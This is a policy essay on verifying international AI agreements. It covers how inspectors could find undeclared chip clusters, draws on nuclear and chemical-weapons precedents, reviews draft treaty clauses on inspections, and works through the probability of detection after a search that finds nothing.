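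Registries are vulnerable to false serial numbers. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites an investigation by The Information into smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. A copied number is normally easy to notice because it turns up in two places, but the inspectors couldn't see the original servers. Inspectors could guard against this by having each chip sign a message with its secret key, which is much harder to copy than a label.

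Scrapped chips are another weak point, because an owner can explain a missing chip by claiming to have thrown it away. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its sales totals, and for CoreWeave it had to assume the company retired about half of its 2022 stock during 2023. If owners retired 5 percent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents each year, a verifier would have to check claims about a million H100-equivalents a year. An agreement could require owners to keep retired chips until inspectors had read their identifiers and seen them crushed. For chips discarded before the agreement began, inspectors would have only whatever disposal records existed.

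## What rights to search would an AI agreement need, and what do present proposals offer?

Inspectors might identify thirty suspicious buildings by satellite and find that 10,000 chips are missing, but they would have to go inside the buildings to find out whether the chips are there. To do that, they need either the state's permission at the time or a right of access that the state accepted earlier. Without access, they can confirm very little of what they suspect. When North Korea kept inspectors out of two undeclared waste sites, the IAEA still had good reason to doubt its declaration, but it couldn't find out how much plutonium the country had made.

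Inspections also help innocent states. If a rival suspects that a dairy with unusually large cooling towers is a hidden data center, an inspector could settle the question in an hour. Without a visit, the dairy remains under suspicion, and the state has no good way to clear it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting a violation according to whose permission the verifier needs. Five need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which the state has to allow. The other two depend on agreed features in the chips.

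The five methods that need no permission mostly produce leads, and a state can try to defeat each of them. For instance, it could put a data center inside a power plant to mask its electricity use, or pump the heat into a large body of water. Baker and colleagues expect satellite pictures and open sources to be especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. But even inspectors with a right to enter any building would need to know which one to search, and Baker and colleagues doubt that inspections would find a data center that is underwater or otherwise well hidden if its operators also keep secrets well.

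### Do nuclear inspectors have the right to look?

On one reading, a comprehensive safeguards agreement already obliges the IAEA to check that a state's declaration is complete. On the other, the agency may check only what the state has declared, unless the state accepts broader checks by joining the Additional Protocol.

Rockwood defends the first reading in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. She worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, where she was responsible for interpreting safeguards agreements. Her first argument comes from the text of the model agreement, which gives the agency an obligation, as well as a right, to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. As noted earlier, the drafters refused to limit inspection to what a state reported.

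Her second argument is that the IAEA's members can hardly have thought the authority came from the Additional Protocol, because they acted before anyone had proposed it. They asked for a completeness check in South Africa in 1991 and called for access to the North Korean sites in February 1993. The program that produced the Protocol began only at the end of that year.

The dispute began in 2012, when Russia challenged the "state-level concept", the IAEA's name for evaluating each state as a whole instead of facility by facility. This surprised Rockwood, because Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and had supported the earlier reforms. The objections raised at that year's General Conference were that the agency might make political judgments about states, that it hadn't defined what information counted as relevant, and that its staff were acting without the members' approval.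 Other governments shared some of these concerns. A few, which Rockwood does not name, even denied that the safeguards agreements themselves let the IAEA verify that a state's declarations are complete.

The critics' best argument is the existence of the Additional Protocol. Governments negotiated this new treaty to help inspectors verify completeness and left each state free to refuse it, which is hard to explain if inspectors already had the authority to do so. The model agreement also confines routine inspections to agreed strategic points, a limit that seems ill-suited to a search for hidden material.

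Rockwood replies that the original agreement gives the IAEA the authority and duty to verify completeness, but only limited means of doing so, such as special inspections. The protocol gives inspectors wider routine access, so they can notice signs of undeclared work earlier.

The critics also tried to discount the historical record, arguing that the decisions on South Africa and North Korea concerned only those countries and that some other decisions were merely chairman's summaries. Rockwood answers that all comprehensive safeguards agreements are the same in substance, and that the Board has used chairman's summaries even to find states in breach.

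Some critics took the middle position that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared material but may not look for them. Rockwood thinks this makes no sense, because an agency that doesn't look is unlikely to find any signs. She recalls a joke Hans Blix told in 1995 about a person who searches for a lost key under a street lamp, knowing it was lost elsewhere, because it is easier to look in the light.

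Rockwood helped to build the position she is defending, but the text and the dates support it. The critics have a stronger case about the IAEA's tools than about its authority, and the agency's own practice partly supports that case. It looks for signs of undeclared activity in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but its policy is to report that a state has none only if the state also has the protocol.

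Rockwood warns that if the narrow reading won, a state without the protocol could stop the IAEA from investigating signs of undeclared material. She gives Iran as an example.

Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this argument by stating that the verifier must check for omissions and listing the places and records it may see. They should also settle what evidence can justify a visit. Blix told the IAEA's Board in 1991 that inspectors should examine all information critically, including tips from the press and intelligence agencies, while others wanted inspectors to rely only on information from official channels.

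### Inspections at undeclared places

The model safeguards agreement does provide one way into undeclared places, the special inspection, which the IAEA requested in North Korea. The agency can request one if it considers its information, including the state's own explanations, inadequate for its job. It doesn't have to believe the site holds nuclear material.

The IAEA has rarely used this power. It carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992, after a new government revealed that the previous one had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985. The new government welcomed the inspectors, but North Korea opposed a special inspection the following year.

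A state that refuses access can still face consequences. Under its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board can refer it to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material, without having to prove that anyone did. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, or a state could avoid any finding against it by refusing access.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a stronger procedure. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory. The Convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state can dispute the boundary of the site, but it has to let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they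 can watch the site's exits while they wait.

#### Managed access

A state that opens any building to foreign inspectors will worry about secrets unrelated to the inspection. The Convention addresses this with "managed access", which lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. The host may also ask the inspectors to pick some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

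An agreement could let the host hide what its machines are computing, provided that inspectors can open racks of their choice and measure the building's power supply. To establish that there is no undeclared cluster, inspectors need to know only whether the building contains AI chips and roughly how many. They can find this out with the screens blank, but not with the racks covered. At a chemical plant, inspectors lose little if the host covers the computers, because they are looking for chemicals.

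An inspector can search for undeclared clusters without learning anything about the owner's models or data. Managed access would therefore be easier to use for this search than for checking what a cluster is doing, which is the purpose of the sealed rooms and trusted clusters described earlier.

#### A right that nobody has used

In the Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, although governments accused one another of violations several times. One plausible reason is that the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. Another is that if the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has moved the evidence, the accuser looks foolish and the host can claim innocence.

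An unused right to search may still deter cheating, since a violator can't be sure that nobody will use it. But it is hard to know how much it deters, and the first request becomes a bigger political step after decades without one.

Ordinary inspections have fared better than challenge inspections. The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Neither side had to accuse the other to arrange one. This suggests that an AI agreement should give inspectors a yearly number of visits to undeclared buildings, which both sides expect them to use, and reserve challenge inspections for serious suspicions.

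### What eight proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten recorded which verification measures each of eight proposals contains. They list challenge inspections among the measures for monitored facilities, though inspectors could also use them at undeclared sites. The table below lists those inspections with the eight kinds of measure for detecting hidden capacity, such as satellite surveillance and whistleblower protections. Besides the proposals already discussed, it includes *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

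| Proposal | Bans training above a set limit | Kinds of detection measure, out of 8 | Challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Yes | 0 | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | Yes | 3 | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | 6 | Yes |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | 4 | Yes |
| Harack and colleagues | No | 5 | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | No | 5 | Yes |
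| Scher and Thiergart | No | 7 | Yes |

Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections. The two that don't are among the four that would ban large training runs. Miotti and colleagues would use satellites, aircraft and power records to find suspicious sites, but don't include challenge inspections to settle the suspicion. Al Ramiah and colleagues include a right to inspect, but none of the listed methods for deciding where to use it. Of the four proposals with a ban, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes both a way to find suspicious sites and a right to inspect them.

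The proposals without a ban concentrate on verification methods, so their longer lists are unsurprising. They also leave some of the hardest choices open. Wasil and colleagues, for example, leave to later research what powers an international institution should have and how it should make decisions. Cankaya's working draft, which is not among the eight, excludes unknown data centers from its scope.

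Koopmanschap and Barten list 15 kinds of measure for monitored sites and 8 for hidden capacity. The average proposal includes just under half of each group, 7 for monitored sites and almost 4 for hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden capacity gets less attention, which is true of the number of ideas. But drafters don't seem to be neglecting the detection measures that exist, since there are fewer to choose from, at least as Koopmanschap and Barten divide them.

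A mark in Koopmanschap and Barten's tables also doesn't show whether the measure would work against a state that resists. They assess only technical feasibility, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop inspectors sooner than technical limits do. One has to read the clauses to see what a verifier could demand.

### A draft treaty, clause by clause

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty with commentary on each article. To stop anyone from building superintelligence, the treaty would ban large training runs and some kinds of research. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A technical body would run the inspections and keep the records. The draft's numbers are best guesses, meant to make the text concrete.

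#### What a state would declare

Article V gives each party 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every cluster on its territory above the draft's low size limit and put it in a declared facility. Large data centers can stay where they are, under private ownership, but the owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into larger sites and use them remotely.

By the same deadline, the party submits a register with the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days. It must give two weeks' notice and wait for approval before moving any AI chips. A state can't explain a missing chip by claiming to have thrown it away, because broken chips count as working until officials certify that they have been destroyed.

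These rules are strong on correctness, and they define completeness clearly, since every cluster above the limit belongs on the register. But the draft's timetable suggests that the first register would be incomplete even in an honest state. Under that timetable, which is in an appendix, the authorities would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth and more than 100 by the hundredth, with two years allowed for the smallest. So on day 120, an inspector who found an unlisted cluster of 50 chips couldn't easily tell whether the state was hiding it or just hadn't found it yet.

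#### Who does the searching

Under Article V, each state mainly searches itself. Its authorities collect reports from owners, review sales records, interview technicians and carry out sting operations against smugglers. International inspectors accompany them, check documents and inventories, and have access to relevant facilities, transport hubs and records.

This is a sensible way to find clusters that a company or university is hiding from its government. It works much less well if the government itself is hiding them, and the commentary admits that a state could deliberately undermine its own search.

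The best protection against this in the draft is access to sales records. The appendix suggests that international inspectors check samples of them, on the grounds that even a classified project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Suppose inspectors choose 30 chips at random from the records of the 110,000 in the state from the earlier example, and ask to see each one. If the state is hiding 10,000 of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one hidden chip is

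1 − (100,000 ÷ 110,000)³⁰ = 94 percent.

That is a good result for 30 requests, and it doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular building. But the records have to include the hidden chips, so the method would miss any that a state had smuggled in or made secretly.

Article VI would have the technical body monitor new chips, starting with their production at the factory. Most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan, which could not simply sign a treaty like this one. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without being a member of the NPT, through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They propose a similar arrangement for its chip factories, with routine and challenge inspections.

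#### The challenge inspection and its veto

Article X provides for inspections of suspected sites. They would work like this:

1. A party with credible information about a dangerous AI activity asks for an inspection. The technical body's analysis can also prompt one.
2. The Executive Council decides by consensus whether to approve it.
3. The state has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
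4. A team that both the accuser and the accused have approved carries out the inspection. It passes on only what is relevant to the agreement.

The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Article X of the draft instead requires every Council member to agree to an inspection. Since the first two members are the United States and China, each could veto an inspection of its own territory.

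The clause would be useful against a third country that both of them suspected. It would help them little against each other, where the need for confidence is particularly acute, according to the appendix. A veto would look suspicious, but a government could always say, sometimes truthfully, that it was protecting military secrets.

Copying the Convention's rule exactly wouldn't solve the problem, because if the accused has no vote on a council of two, the accuser decides alone and can send inspectors wherever it likes. A larger council would help, as would giving each side a fixed number of inspections that the other can't refuse. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any party's territory, so one simple change would be to stop requiring approval for inspections within that limit.

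Twenty visits a year is not many for a search. The satellite search in the earlier example left about 30 buildings to visit, so inspectors could cover about two thirds of them in a year. If they were looking for clusters of 100 chips, the same kind of search would leave at least 430 buildings, which would take more than 21 years to visit.

The requirement of credible information may be a bigger obstacle. Each building on the shorter list has only about a 3 percent chance of being the cluster, so a council that wanted to refuse could reasonably say that this wasn't credible information. Article X is much better suited to a tip from a whistleblower who names an address than to a systematic search.

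#### Time to empty the building

The 24-hour limit is much shorter than the Convention's 108 hours, and it should be, because AI chips leave no chemical traces. The 10,000 chips at the hidden eleventh site would fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each. To remove them all in a day, the state would have to carry out one every 69 seconds while foreign officials searched the trucks. The empty building would also look strange, because it would still have 10 megawatts of power and cooling. But a cluster of 320 chips is only 40 servers, which a crew could remove in an afternoon.

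The 24 hours begin when the Council calls for the inspection. If the accused state sits on the Council, it learns of the request beforehand and can start packing up equipment during the debate. The officials who are supposed to watch the exits also need time to reach the site.

#### From suspicion to force

Article XI sets out a gentler procedure for an ordinary dispute. A party with a concern tells the other, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't settle the matter, the Council can ask for documents or an inspection. If it finds a violation, it can also impose extra monitoring or call for sanctions, but such decisions require consensus too.

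Article XII depends much less on the Council. It would let any party take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. They are supposed to be a last resort, and the Council would review each one.

Under the treaty, if the United States suspected a secret Chinese cluster, it would need China's agreement to inspect the building but not to attack it. The treaty would be safer if the right to inspect were at least as easy to use as the right to strike, because a government that can't check a suspicion may act on it anyway.

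Under the draft, the two powers would also watch each other independently. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both, unfiltered. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation, or deliberately conceal anything from them. These measures would make each side's suspicions better informed but would not give either side a way to resolve them on the ground.

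### Military and classified data centers

A state that wanted to hide a cluster would probably consider a military base first. The base already has guards, secrecy and an independent power supply, and foreigners normally have no reason to be there. Scher and colleagues say that a rival may not be able to gather intelligence at military facilities. The host also has a legitimate reason to refuse a visit, whether or not the base contains AI chips.

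Article VII of the draft agreement covers sensitive facilities but allows verification to differ between sites. A sensitive facility might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when they do enter. The commentary presents this clause as a compromise, since intelligence agencies and armed forces may want no monitoring at all. It also notes a risk that other parties would find the lighter treatment unfair.

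The compromise helps with clusters that the state has declared. If a military data center is on the register, instruments could measure its power use without revealing its data. To check for an undeclared cluster on a base, inspectors would first need to get in, and for that Article VII provides only the challenge inspection.

Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding much of the problem by banning AI data centers at sensitive military facilities, where they warn that inspections would carry a higher risk of leaking sensitive information. The ban's main advantage is that inspectors wouldn't need to know what the chips on a base were doing, because a large cluster there would itself be a violation. Managed access is better suited to finding a cluster than to determining its use, because the host could cover everything in a hall except what shows whether the racks contain AI chips.

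Armed forces might not accept such a ban, because they increasingly want AI for their own work and would have to run it in a monitored building elsewhere. Allowing a limited number of declared military clusters might be easier to negotiate, but every exception gives a state somewhere to put extra chips.

Nuclear safeguards have a similar exception. The NPT prohibits nuclear explosives but permits some other military uses of nuclear material, such as reactors for submarines. A state can withdraw material from safeguards for such a use, but it must first make arrangements with the IAEA and can't remove the material from its declaration just by calling it military. The same principle would suit AI chips. A state would declare them first and then negotiate how closely anyone may inspect them.

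Inspectors can also learn something without entering a site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they stayed outside certain former missile factories and checked what came out. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, and x-ray some of them. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so searching vehicles would be less reliable. However, a data center must draw electricity and give off heat. Instruments at the edge of a base could show that it used too little power for a cluster of 10,000 chips, but they couldn't rule out a cluster of 320, whose power use would be hard to distinguish from that of the barracks and workshops.

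### What present rules allow

Laws in force cover what developers and buyers report, and give little help in finding unreported clusters. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification concerns the model and doesn't list the clusters that trained it.

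If a developer fails to report a model, the Commission can still classify it as risky, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can also demand documents and evaluate the model. So a developer who released a powerful model without notifying anyone might well get caught. But someone has to notice the model first, and the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. For both reasons, the Act would not reach a government's secret cluster.

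Export controls come closer to a right of search. Under the American Blue Lantern program, which Wasil and colleagues offer as a precedent, the State Department checks exports of defense equipment before it grants a license, before shipment and after delivery. An official can visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. A similar program for AI chips could detect a declared buyer that had passed its chips on to someone else. But the officials would visit addresses listed in license files, and the owner of a hidden cluster would try to stay out of those files.

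## How much confidence can a search that finds nothing give?

Suppose a state gives inspectors all the access they request. The inspectors study satellite pictures, count chips, interview staff and visit every suspicious building, and they find no undeclared cluster. Either there isn't one or they missed it. To judge which is more likely, the verifier needs the detection probability (the chance that the search would have found a cluster if one existed) and an estimate of how likely a hidden cluster was before the search.

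### What an empty search changes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two numbers. If p is the chance of a hidden cluster before the search and d is the detection probability, the chance after an empty search is

p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the chance p that a state has a hidden cluster is 20 percent, and the chance d that a search would find it is 90 percent. Out of 1,000 such states, 200 have a hidden cluster, and inspectors find 180 of them. They find nothing in the other 820 states, 20 of which have a hidden cluster, so the chance that a state has one after a search finds nothing is 20 ÷ 820, or 2.4 percent. If d is only 50 percent, inspectors miss 100 clusters and that chance rises to 100 ÷ 900, or 11 percent.

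This assumes that inspectors have cleared every false lead. If the state has kept them out of a building, the search is unfinished and doesn't count as one that found nothing.

| Chance of a hidden cluster before the search | After an empty search with 50% detection | After an empty search with 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |

Governments will start with different levels of suspicion about each other. Baker and colleagues give the example of a verifier that might settle for 90 percent confidence that a state complies. A government that starts with a 20 percent suspicion of a violation reaches that level if a search with a 56 percent chance of detecting one finds nothing. One that starts at 50 percent needs an 89 percent chance of detection, and one that starts at 5 percent needs no search because it is already 95 percent confident.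 Governments may therefore find it easier to negotiate a required detection probability than a required level of confidence, because the detection probability doesn't depend on how much they trust each other.

The detection probability also depends on the cluster's size. Suppose the 20 percent suspicion combines a 10 percent chance of a cluster of 10,000 chips, which the search would find nine times out of ten, and a 10 percent chance of one of 320 chips, which it would find one time in ten. After an empty search, the chance of the large cluster is about 1 percent, but the chance of the small one is still 10 percent.

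All these inputs are illustrative. No one has measured how often a search finds a cluster that a government is trying to hide, and the nuclear record doesn't provide that rate either. Baker found that the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear agreement had no known major failures, but he counted at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there were three attempts, a system with only a 50 percent chance of detecting each one would still catch all of them one time in eight. The count also omits any attempts that nobody discovered.

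### Combining several methods

If three methods each have a 50 percent chance of finding a cluster and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent.

Detection methods often aren't independent, meaning that a cluster that escapes one is more likely than others to escape the next. For example, a state could put its chips inside a working aluminum smelter, which would explain the cooling equipment in satellite photographs, the heat in thermal images and the power use in electricity records. If a cluster escapes each method only when it has a disguise that defeats all three, then three methods that each have a 50 percent chance of detecting it still have only a 50 percent chance combined.

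Most cases probably lie in between. If the state has a 30 percent chance of finding a disguise that defeats all three methods, and the methods are otherwise independent, together they catch 68 percent of clusters, although each still catches half. Adding a method that fails for a different reason would help more. For example, using a smelter as a disguise doesn't explain why chips are missing from the sales records or prevent an electrician from revealing the cluster.

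Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They call the layers "largely independent" and argue that each, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. This claim is about the layers' design and doesn't imply that their failures are statistically independent. If they were, six layers that each detect 50 percent of hidden clusters would together detect 98 percent.

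The paper gives reasons to expect less for hidden clusters. Its three technical layers rely on tracking chips from the factory or on locks that stop chips and servers from running forbidden work. But Baker and colleagues concede that these locks are "only partly redundant" with the other layers, because someone must first find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters. All three layers could miss a cluster of old chips that nobody has found. Their hardware and software must also be secured against a state that designs, makes or operates some of it.

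The other three layers depend heavily on people, so a state can weaken all of them by using a small, carefully vetted and closely watched group. The intelligence layer depends less on someone talking, because agencies can also intercept messages and break into computers. So far, though, developers have needed large teams. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that these numbers could fall as AI automates more of the work.

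When looking for hidden clusters, a cautious verifier might therefore count the six layers as two groups, one based on chips and one on people. If each group independently has a 50 percent chance of detecting a cluster, together they have a 75 percent chance, well below the 98 percent for six independent layers.

Some connections between the layers do help the verifier, because a state may have to expose itself to one layer to get around another. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people at the manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip design. Each of them could report it. A state that hid its cluster underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers.

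### The least watched route

Using several methods to look for the same violation increases the chance of catching it, but methods that look for different violations don't combine in this way, because a cheater needs to evade only one of them.

Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent of hidden clusters. A rational cheater would choose the hidden cluster, as Baker and colleagues point out, so the overall chance of detection is about 30 percent. Better audits of declared sites would not change that figure, but a search that caught 40 percent of hidden clusters would raise it by ten points.

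The opposite holds when declared sites are the weak point. If audits caught only 10 percent of violations there, a cheater would have no reason to build anywhere else. Better audits would then raise the overall detection rate until it reached 30 percent, at which point the hidden cluster would become the cheater's better choice.

The argument assumes that the cheater knows the odds and can choose freely. Baker and colleagues note that high costs might lead a cheater to take the riskier route, and that their rule ignores small violations spread over several routes.

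Good audits of declared sites can still help after hidden sites have become the weakest point in verification, because a hidden site costs more and takes longer. A state could start a forbidden training run at a declared site immediately. If audits rule that out, the state has to find another building, power, staff and chips. Chips taken from the declared site would leave a gap in the inventory, and sales records might reveal chips that were never declared. Any new construction also gives the verifier more time to notice.

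Some potential cheaters have only one way to cheat. A company that rents chips in a declared data center, for example, might be able to misreport a training run but not build a secret facility. The audit's 95 percent is the relevant figure for that company, even if its government could cheat in other ways.

### When the risk of discovery deters cheating

A state may decide not to cheat even if inspectors would probably miss its cluster. In the simplest model, cheating doesn't pay if

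detection probability × penalty > chance of escape × gain.

Suppose a state would gain 100 units by cheating undetected and lose 200 if caught. At a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected loss from cheating (0.5 × 200 = 100) exceeds the expected gain (0.5 × 100 = 50), so the state is better off complying.

Now suppose the state thinks that a hidden cluster would give it a decisive military lead, worth 1,000 units. The expected gain rises to 500 while the expected penalty stays at 100, so the state cheats. To deter it with the same penalty, the verifier would need a detection probability above

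gain ÷ (gain + penalty) = 1,000 ÷ 1,200 = 83 percent.

In the first case the required figure is only 33 percent. That is still more than the 30 percent for the least watched route in the example, so 95 percent detection at declared sites wouldn't deter this state either.

The penalty in the formula is the penalty the state expects. If it thinks there is only an even chance that other governments would impose sanctions worth 200 units, the expected penalty is 100. Carlson and colleagues call it "obvious" that a high ability to detect violations brings a high deterrent effect, but this holds only if discovery has serious consequences. Inspectors had exposed the flaws in North Korea's declaration by 1993, but the country later built nuclear weapons.

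Deterrence also depends on the state's own estimate of how likely it is to be caught. An intelligence agency's secret method for finding clusters may catch a cheater, but it can't deter a government that doesn't suspect the method exists. Baker expects that states will rarely make the opposite error of overestimating their chance of being caught, because experts examine important verification systems closely and would probably notice a weak one.

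Baker adds a danger that the simple formula leaves out, which is that if verification is weak, a state that would prefer to comply may cheat because it expects its rivals to cheat first. Better detection can therefore make a state's own cheating riskier and also make the state less afraid of being the only one to comply.

### Finding a cluster in time

To prevent harm, inspectors have to find a violation before the state finishes what it set out to do. The IAEA's inspection intervals reflect this. The traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium, which needs more processing.

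An AI verifier could similarly start from the length of a training run. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Suppose a search has a 90 percent chance of finding such a cluster within a year, and the chance is the same each day. The probability that it finds the cluster within 29 days is only

1 − 0.1^(29 ÷ 365) = 17 percent.

If the state also spends four months building the site, and inspectors are as likely to notice it during construction as during operation, the chance of finding it before training ends rises to about 61 percent. A state that puts the chips in an existing building avoids much of that risk.

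Inspectors then need time to confirm what they have found, and governments need time to respond. Discovery after training can still lead to a penalty, and that prospect may deter a state. But late discovery can't undo the training or recover every copy of the model, and a state that has gained a decisive lead might be able to ignore the penalty.

The result of a search that finds nothing goes out of date. If inspectors searched a country in January and found nothing, the result is no evidence about a cluster assembled in March.

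### Why the IAEA has no detection rate for secret plants

For declared material, the IAEA can set numerical goals and estimate how well it meets them. Its targets for judging inspections included a detection probability, as well as the significant quantities and time limits. Inspectors know how many containers a facility has, how many they measured and how accurate the measurements were. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* uses such information in a simulation to estimate the chance of detecting losses of up to two significant quantities.

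Researchers have long wanted a similar figure for secret activity. *IAEA safeguards and detection of undeclared nuclear activities*, a conference paper from the Netherlands Energy Research Foundation, argued that concerns about the spread of nuclear weapons called for one. Canty and Avenhaus (1994) took up the problem in *Detection of undeclared activity: Quantifying the unquantifiable*.

Inspectors cannot sample secret plants because they have no list of them. In *Expert Elicitation and the Problem of Detecting Undeclared Activities*, Pilat, Budlong-Sylvester and Stanbor write that detection probabilities are well understood for declared material, but that the effectiveness of measures against secret activity is uncertain. They suggest that the IAEA might rely more on experience as it uses the newer measures. But a search that finds nothing adds little to that experience, because nobody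 can tell whether it missed something.

The IAEA seems to have chosen to measure effort instead. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno 2022) reports that the agency's presentations suggest targets for undeclared activity would specify how often analysts do particular studies and, where possible, how often inspectors visit. Such targets are more honest than an invented probability, and member states can check whether the agency has met them. But a target of four studies a year doesn't establish whether the chance of finding a secret plant is 90 percent or 10 percent.

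Without a detection rate, it is also hard to decide how to divide work between searching for secret activity and checking declared material and facilities. In *How Much is Enough?*, Renda, Cojazzi and Kim (2016) described this balance as unresolved and warned that inspectors who underestimate what a state can do may miss a violation or find it too late.

Carlson and colleagues point out that the significant quantity doesn't apply to the search for undeclared nuclear activity, because even a small undeclared experiment breaks the rules. An AI agreement that covers only clusters above a certain size would have an advantage here, because inspectors would at least have a definite target and could report a result for that size.

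### What the IAEA's annual conclusions claim

The IAEA used to give much the same conclusion for all kinds of safeguards agreement. Carlson and colleagues quote its conclusion for 1986 that the material under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. That conclusion could be true even if a state was running a secret weapons program with undeclared uranium.

Since the IAEA's statement for 2003, its conclusion about a state has depended on the state's agreements. If the state has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the conclusion covers material placed under safeguards. If it also has the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It can do so only if it finds no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities.

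A state that joins the protocol doesn't receive this conclusion automatically, since the first evaluation can take several years. For 2024, the IAEA reported that 137 states had both agreements in force. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them, but for 61 its conclusion covered only declared material. An EU statement in 2026 again put the number at 75, with 63 evaluations still under way.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA keeps a working assumption that a state already has secret plants for making weapon parts until the state has the protocol and the agency has ruled out undeclared activity there. An AI verifier could likewise assume that a state it hasn't thoroughly searched already has a hidden cluster, and watch more closely for chips, data or models leaving the state's declared sites.

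Even the broader conclusion means only that the IAEA looked, with the powers and information it had, and found no indication of a secret plant. The IAEA has not proved that there is none or calculated the odds of one.

### Partial assurance or false comfort?

Baker argues for starting with an incomplete system because the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, used inspections for intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range missiles, where more was at stake. A limited system for AI would let governments find out whether they could tolerate inspections, and would make a stronger one easier to adopt later.

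Roberts, a critic of nuclear safeguards, writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the IAEA appeared to meet its timeliness goals while the violations continued. Another critique, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, reports that the agency's own director of safeguards conceded that even the Additional Protocol's powers couldn't ensure the discovery of all undeclared activity.

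Koopmanschap and Barten set a stricter standard for AI, under which a search succeeds only if it misses nothing above the threshold. This standard makes sense if a single hidden cluster could cause a catastrophe. An 11 percent chance that a rival has one might be tolerable under an agreement to share safety tests, but not under a ban meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

Even then, the parties should compare the 11 percent with what would happen without an agreement, when a rival could openly build as many clusters as it liked. A partial system leaves a state worse off mainly if the state trusts it too much, for example by cutting back its own intelligence work or holding back its AI program while a rival cheats.

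Verifiers could reduce that danger by stating the limits of each conclusion. For example, they could write "We found no sign of an undeclared cluster above 10,000 H100s as of June, but we could not enter two military bases" instead of "We found no undeclared clusters," which would lead readers to trust the result too much. A government could then decide whether the more limited finding is enough for the risk it is taking.

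Baker's argument also depends on governments closing the gaps in time. In the nuclear case, 25 years passed between the model safeguards agreement and the Model Additional Protocol. Governments might have much less time under an AI agreement, because a hidden cluster too small to matter when the agreement begins could become dangerous within a few years as training grows more efficient.
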